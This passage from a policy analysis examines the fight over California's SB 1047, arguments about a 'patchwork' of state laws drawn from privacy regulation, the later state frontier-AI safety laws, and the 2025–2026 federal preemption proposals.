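The most important difference is that the privacy law governs residents' data, while SB 1047 would have governed how a company builds a product that everyone uses. A company can delete a Californian's data and keep a Texan's, but it trains one model for every state. A coalition that wrote to Newsom in August similarly complained that SB 1047 "regulates model development" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024).

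In practice, California's privacy law also had effects outside the state. In 2018 Justin Brookman of Consumers Union predicted to KQED that many companies would apply its standards nationally, because sorting users by state was more trouble than it was worth. Microsoft did extend the CCPA's main rights to customers across the country. It did so voluntarily, though, and a developer under SB 1047 would have had much less choice about whether to apply California's rules elsewhere. The privacy law's opponents had also argued in 2018 that one state should not change the rules of a global network, so that objection predates the debate over SB 1047.

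Lofgren and Eshoo's other example makes their distinction harder to maintain. California's clean air rules govern how manufacturers build cars, and they have affected cars sold far outside the state. If the two members were willing to defend those rules, national effects alone can't be a reason for a state to defer to Congress. They could reply that Congress expressly allowed California to seek permission for its own car standards but had never given the state a special role in AI.

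The argument about models released elsewhere is weaker than it looks. A large American company that did business in California could not have escaped SB 1047 by releasing a model from Texas. Gandhi explained that responsibility for a modified model would have passed from the original developer to a second one only if the second spent more than $10 million on further training. The argument applies to a foreign developer with no business in California, but a federal safety law would have trouble reaching that developer too, even if the federal government has more ways to put pressure on a foreign government.

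On national security, Wiener replied that two former defense officials had endorsed the bill, and that testing models for catastrophic risks could only make the country safer. The officials' support shows that people with relevant experience did not regard the bill as interference, but it doesn't settle whether a state attorney general could judge a developer's tests for biological weapons risk. OpenAI's point about scarce expertise is strongest on that question.

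OpenAI's analogy to the telephone and the internet works less well. Federal regulation of telephones rests on laws Congress passed and an agency it created, the Federal Communications Commission. As of August 2024, Congress had done neither for advanced AI models. On the internet, Congress had left a gap in privacy law, which the CCPA filled.

Gandhi is right that Congress could legally override California later, but the history of privacy law makes this less reassuring. Congress could have overridden the CCPA in 2022, but California's leaders helped prevent that. Opponents of SB 1047 therefore had good reason to fear that it would be hard to replace.

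### Did Pelosi, Eshoo and Barragán contradict themselves?

All three defended California's power to go further than Congress on privacy in 2022, when the issue was whether Congress should take a power away from the states. Two years later they opposed a California AI bill, which raised the different question of whether California should use its power in a particular way. These positions are compatible, because a person can believe that a state has the right to pass a law and still think the law is bad.

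Pelosi fits this description fairly well. In late August she said on the radio that California had "the responsibility to do the right thing", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. She objected that SB 1047 would not achieve this. Barragán signed only the letter of August 15, which focused on the bill's content.

Eshoo has more to explain, because she also signed the August 19 letter asking the state to defer. Her 2022 argument that Congress had not shown it could keep up with new technology applied at least as well to AI. She was not simply reversing herself, since she and Lofgren argued that AI should be treated differently because the federal interest in it is large. But a large federal interest gives Congress a reason to act without making it more likely to do so.

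### The veto

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait, but he opposed the bill itself. In his message of September 29, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. His objections were closer to those in Lofgren's first letter than to OpenAI's. He thought the bill was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the evidence he wanted, but he did not tell the legislature to wait for it.

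Newsom seems to have meant what he said about acting alone. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047. He said in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) that it would establish "state-level oversight" of advanced AI.

Lofgren welcomed the veto and went further than the governor had. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were both working on it. Four days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to the members who had asked for the veto and reminded them that they had cited work in Congress as an alternative to the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). MacKenzie's *ARI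 Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports that the group asked them to start with protections for whistleblowers, a part of SB 1047 they had praised.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener again argued that California should lead on AI as it had on data privacy and net neutrality. He called the veto a missed chance to do so and said that, given Congress's "continuing paralysis", it left developers with no binding restrictions. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that he was still making the case in Washington in February 2026, saying that states should be free to act on AI and other technology, without the threat of preemption, for as long as Congress did not.

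## Do differing state laws do harm, as opponents of SB 1047 warned?

Differing state laws create extra work for companies, but the best evidence from privacy measures the cost of having any privacy law, not the cost of having several different ones. The three state laws on advanced AI that followed SB 1047 overlap much more than they conflict. The objection that one large state can end up setting the rules for everyone is harder to answer.

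### What the opponents warned of

Three industry letters from late August 2024 claimed that differing state laws do harm. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said that federal policy, "rather than a patchwork of state laws", would foster innovation and help the United States lead on global standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) said that the bill would duplicate federal efforts, and warned that a "potential new patchwork" could discourage the use of open models, which small businesses rely on to compete with larger ones.

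Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association, made a similar argument without using the word "patchwork". In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), they told Newsom that the federal AI Safety Institute was already working with leading companies on a consistent national approach, and that states like California had limited budgets for such work.

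None of the three letters estimated the cost of a patchwork or named another state's law that SB 1047 would clash with. SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind, so its supporters could fairly reply that one bill is not a patchwork. But the opponents were predicting one, and other states did pass laws on advanced AI within two years.

The word "patchwork" also covers several different harms. A company might have to pay repeatedly for nearly the same work, or face two laws that it can't obey at once. Small firms might suffer most from either problem. And a large state might in effect set national policy, even if no other state passed a law.

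### What have state privacy laws cost?

Supporters of preemption have used an estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) puts the cost of complying with other states' privacy laws at $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual cost.

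They first counted the privacy restrictions each state had passed since 2003. They gave restrictions more weight in industries that spend more on software per worker, and compared the result with each industry's profits. Each additional restriction was associated with a fall in profits of about 0.39 percent. The CCPA counted as ten restrictions, which implied a loss of $46 billion a year in California and another $32 billion elsewhere. Finally, they assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws of varying strictness over 15 years.

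The paper calls this a "rough cost projection", but a more basic problem is that the formula doesn't measure how much state laws differ. It adds up the restrictions in every state, weighted by the size of the state's consumer industries, without checking whether they are the same restrictions. If all 50 states copied the CCPA word for word, the formula would assign a small state's companies almost twice the burden of a single national law with the same text. Identical state laws do cost somewhat more than one law, since each state has its own enforcers, but hardly twice as much.

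The $1 trillion therefore overstates what companies would save if Congress replaced the state laws with one law, because they would have to pay to comply with that law too. The small business figure is also little evidence of whether small firms suffer more, because the authors divided the losses according to small firms' share of each state's payroll.

Castro and colleagues checked their $46 billion against an estimate of $55 billion "annually" from a study for California's attorney general, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019). But the $55 billion was a one-time cost, which the study described as a "back of the envelope" figure for initial compliance. Spread over ten years, it would come to $5.5 billion a year.

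Even that may be far too high. Roland-Holst and colleagues assumed that 75 percent of California businesses would have to comply, at a cost of $50,000 each for the smallest and $2 million for those with more than 500 employees. They took these amounts from a survey that covered only companies with at least 500 employees, and called the result an upper bound. That 75 percent came to about 570,000 businesses, but only about 16,000 had the $25 million in revenue that automatically brought a business under the act. Smaller businesses could still be covered if they handled or sold enough data, so the true number was uncertain.

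Both studies had sponsors with an interest in the subject, though the flaws in the $1 trillion estimate would matter whoever had paid for it. California's Department of Justice, which was writing the CCPA's regulations, paid for the 2019 assessment. ITIF's *Our Supporters* currently includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the CTA, but the list may have been different in 2022.

Later research has used actual spending. *The cost of privacy* (Gupta, McGowan and Ongena, 2023) compared banks in California with banks in other states before and after the CCPA, and found that the act raised the average bank's operating expenses by $880,000 a quarter. It also compared mortgages on either side of California's border and estimated that the act added $4,350 to the lifetime cost of an average loan. The act affected borrowers in poorer areas more, because much of the expense was fixed and they tend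 to take out smaller loans.

An effect that large is surprising, since the CCPA exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. If the estimate is right, a privacy law can be expensive, and its fixed costs favor larger companies. But the estimate doesn't measure how much a second or third state law adds to the cost. A federal law modeled on the CCPA might have imposed similar costs on banks nationwide.

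The evidence on small firms is also mixed. Roland-Holst and colleagues expected them to bear a disproportionate share of the costs at first, but thought the gap would narrow as other companies began to sell cheap compliance services. At the June 2026 House hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Her testimony is evidence that businesses find the differences burdensome, but many of the smallest are exempt because they fall below the state laws' size thresholds.

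### How different are the privacy laws?

The best evidence that state privacy laws are similar comes from ITIF itself. Johnson's *The State of Privacy* (2026) compared 21 of them, leaving out Florida's because it covers only very large companies. Nineteen use essentially the same definition of personal data. All 21 let people get a copy of their data, move it to another service and delete it, and all but Iowa's and Utah's let them correct it. Johnson found more significant areas of agreement than disagreement, though she still wanted Congress to override them all.

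The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has described the laws in much the same way. Crenshaw (2026), a senior official there, wrote that most states had followed Virginia's approach and that California and Maryland were stricter "outlier states". He objected both to the patchwork and to those two states' rules, which he considered too strict. A federal law at Virginia's level would solve both problems for companies, but it would solve the second by weakening Californians' rights.

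State regulators have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same similarity. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the agency and six state attorneys general told the Senate that worries about a patchwork were "overstated" because states had deliberately built on each other's laws. They had an interest in defending their own powers, but Johnson's comparison largely supports their factual claim.

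Complying with similar laws still costs money. Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope* (2026) points to differences in definitions, exemptions, size thresholds and deadlines for answering requests. The law professor Eric Goldman argued that a privacy specialist has to review even small differences to find out whether they matter. In *Some Lessons Learned from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, he said that this expense probably brings consumers little if each state gives them about the same rights. This is a more convincing case against the patchwork than the $1 trillion figure, but it suggests a much smaller harm.

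### Can a company just follow the strictest law?

If one state gives a company 30 days to answer a request and another gives it 45, the company can answer everyone within 30 days. It can also use the broadest definition of personal data. Supporters of state laws often assume that companies will follow the strictest rule in this way, and Roland-Holst and colleagues expected many companies to apply California's requirements to all their products.

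A study of European privacy law suggests that many companies won't extend the strictest law's protections to all their customers. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to October 2019, a period in which the European Union's strict new privacy law took effect. Most of the American services gave European users more protection than they gave Americans. The gap between European and American law was wider than the gaps between most state laws, so companies might find it less worthwhile to treat Texans differently from Californians. Still, the study shows that treating customers differently by location can be practical.

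Companies therefore have to choose between two of the harms. If they apply the strictest rule to everyone, they avoid some duplicated work but let the strictest state set the standard for the country. If they apply each state's rule only to its own residents, they limit the strictest state's influence but have to maintain several systems. Following the strictest rule therefore answers complaints about cost better than complaints about California's influence.

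In September 2022, ITIF vice president Daniel Castro objected that no single state should "try to set the standard for the rest of the country". People in other states don't elect California's legislature, so the objection has some force even if the rules are good. The objection applied more strongly to SB 1047 than to the CCPA, because the bill's duties on model training would have left companies almost no way to treat Californians separately.

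### What happened when other states regulated AI?

By July 2026 three states had passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two will take effect at the start of 2027. A presentation by the law firm FKKS lists the same main features for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using over 10^26 operations, and both require a safety framework, transparency reports and reports of safety incidents.

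Suppose a company covered by both laws discovers an incident at noon on March 1, 2027, and both laws require it to report the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline falls at noon on March 4, if the clock starts at discovery. California's 15-day deadline falls on March 16. A company that prepares its report for New York and sends California a copy the same day meets both. (SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so New York's isn't always the stricter one.)

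The company's lawyers still have to check the incident against each state's definition, file with two agencies and answer questions from both. If the company fails to report, both states could penalize it. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028.

| Duty | How the laws differ | Effect on a company covered by all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | California and New York both require one | One document can serve both if it includes everything each law asks for |
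| Incident reports | Usually 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The shorter deadline absorbs the longer one, but separate filings remain |
| Independent audit | Illinois requires one every year from 2028 | A new cost that following the other two laws does not cover |
| Enforcement | Each state investigates and penalizes violations itself | The risks add up |

None of these duties conflict, as they would if, for example, one state required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. Some costs do add up, but they fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the Chamber's warning about small businesses hardly applies directly. Small businesses could still suffer if a large developer withheld an open model, but these laws mainly require disclosure, which gives developers little reason to do that.

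Three laws are a small sample, and two of them haven't taken effect. If ten states each required an audit by their own standards, costs would rise much faster than they do when states set different filing deadlines. But so far, legislators have mostly copied the framework and changed details, as they did with privacy laws.

### The privacy example in the moratorium fight

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the ban was needed to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, LAist reported. His committee approved the bill 30 to 24, along party lines. The ban would have removed state rules without setting a federal standard.

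State lawmakers answered with the privacy example. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a June 2025 letter in which 260 of them, including 130 Republicans, cited "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms" as a reason not to bar state AI laws until Congress acted. Wiener had used this argument to defend a Democratic bill in California, and now lawmakers from both parties were making it in nearly equal numbers.

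State legislators including Gonzalez and Hester, writing with the AI researcher Gary Marcus, attacked the patchwork argument more directly in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. They called the choice between state laws and a coherent federal law a false one, because Congress was offering no such law. They added that the ban would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy legislation, even though no federal privacy bill had passed. That was an exaggeration, since the ban covered only AI and automated decisions. But the CPPA and the attorneys general had a similar, narrower worry. More than a dozen state privacy laws let people opt out of automated processing used for important decisions, and the ban threatened those rights.

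California's House Democrats joined the opposition on June 5. *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025) gives the text of their letter to Senate leaders, in which they objected to blocking state rules "without any meaningful federal alternative". They pointed out that Congress had drawn on years of state experience when it wrote the Take It Down Act. Matsui had not signed the 2024 letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, but a member who had signed it could also have opposed the moratorium without contradiction.

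The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. Lawmakers opposed that attempt too, in a letter from the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025), and Congress left preemption out of the bill in December. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. FKKS noted that the order did not itself override any of those laws.

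Wiener again cited privacy when he spoke in Washington in February 2026. According to Route Fifty, he called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about a problem and also forbid states to address it. But he said SB 53 would make a good national standard, as long as it wasn't the only one. He was still open to a federal law, provided it set a minimum that states could exceed.

The history of privacy law can also support preemption. Johnson argued that the longer Congress waits to pass a privacy law, the more states will enact their own and the harder the differences will be to undo. For AI, this is a reason for Congress to act while only three states regulate the most advanced models, before 22 sets of state officials are defending their own laws. It is a good argument for a prompt federal standard, but not for the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed much of the pressure on Congress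 to write one.

### The federal bills of 2026

Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use or deploy the models. Obernolte called the draft a step toward "a clear federal framework" that would promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks.

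The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. A company would then follow one set of rules instead of three. Scott Peters, who was among the Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, according to Government Technology, joined in releasing the draft.

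The three-year limit resembles the longer waiting period for states that Kirk Nahra suggested for privacy in 2022. It partly addresses the fear that states would be stuck with outdated federal rules, though three years is a long time in AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake".

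More than 100 organizations also objected to the line between development and deployment. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, they argued that if a state forbids a model to help users build a bioweapon, the developer must comply largely by changing how it trains the model. The company could then claim that the state was regulating development. The draft's exemption for laws on use might defeat that claim in court, but a state with a small legal budget might not risk the case. The groups also said that states had "intentionally harmonized" their AI laws. That is broadly true of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though Illinois's audit requirement shows that harmonized laws can still add duties.

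A separate Senate proposal would go further on safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

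On safety, that proposal is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, since SB 1047 would also have kept some models off the market. If the Senate passed such a bill, states would lose some of their power, but the public might get stronger protection than any of the three state laws provides. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither proposal, and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect in January.
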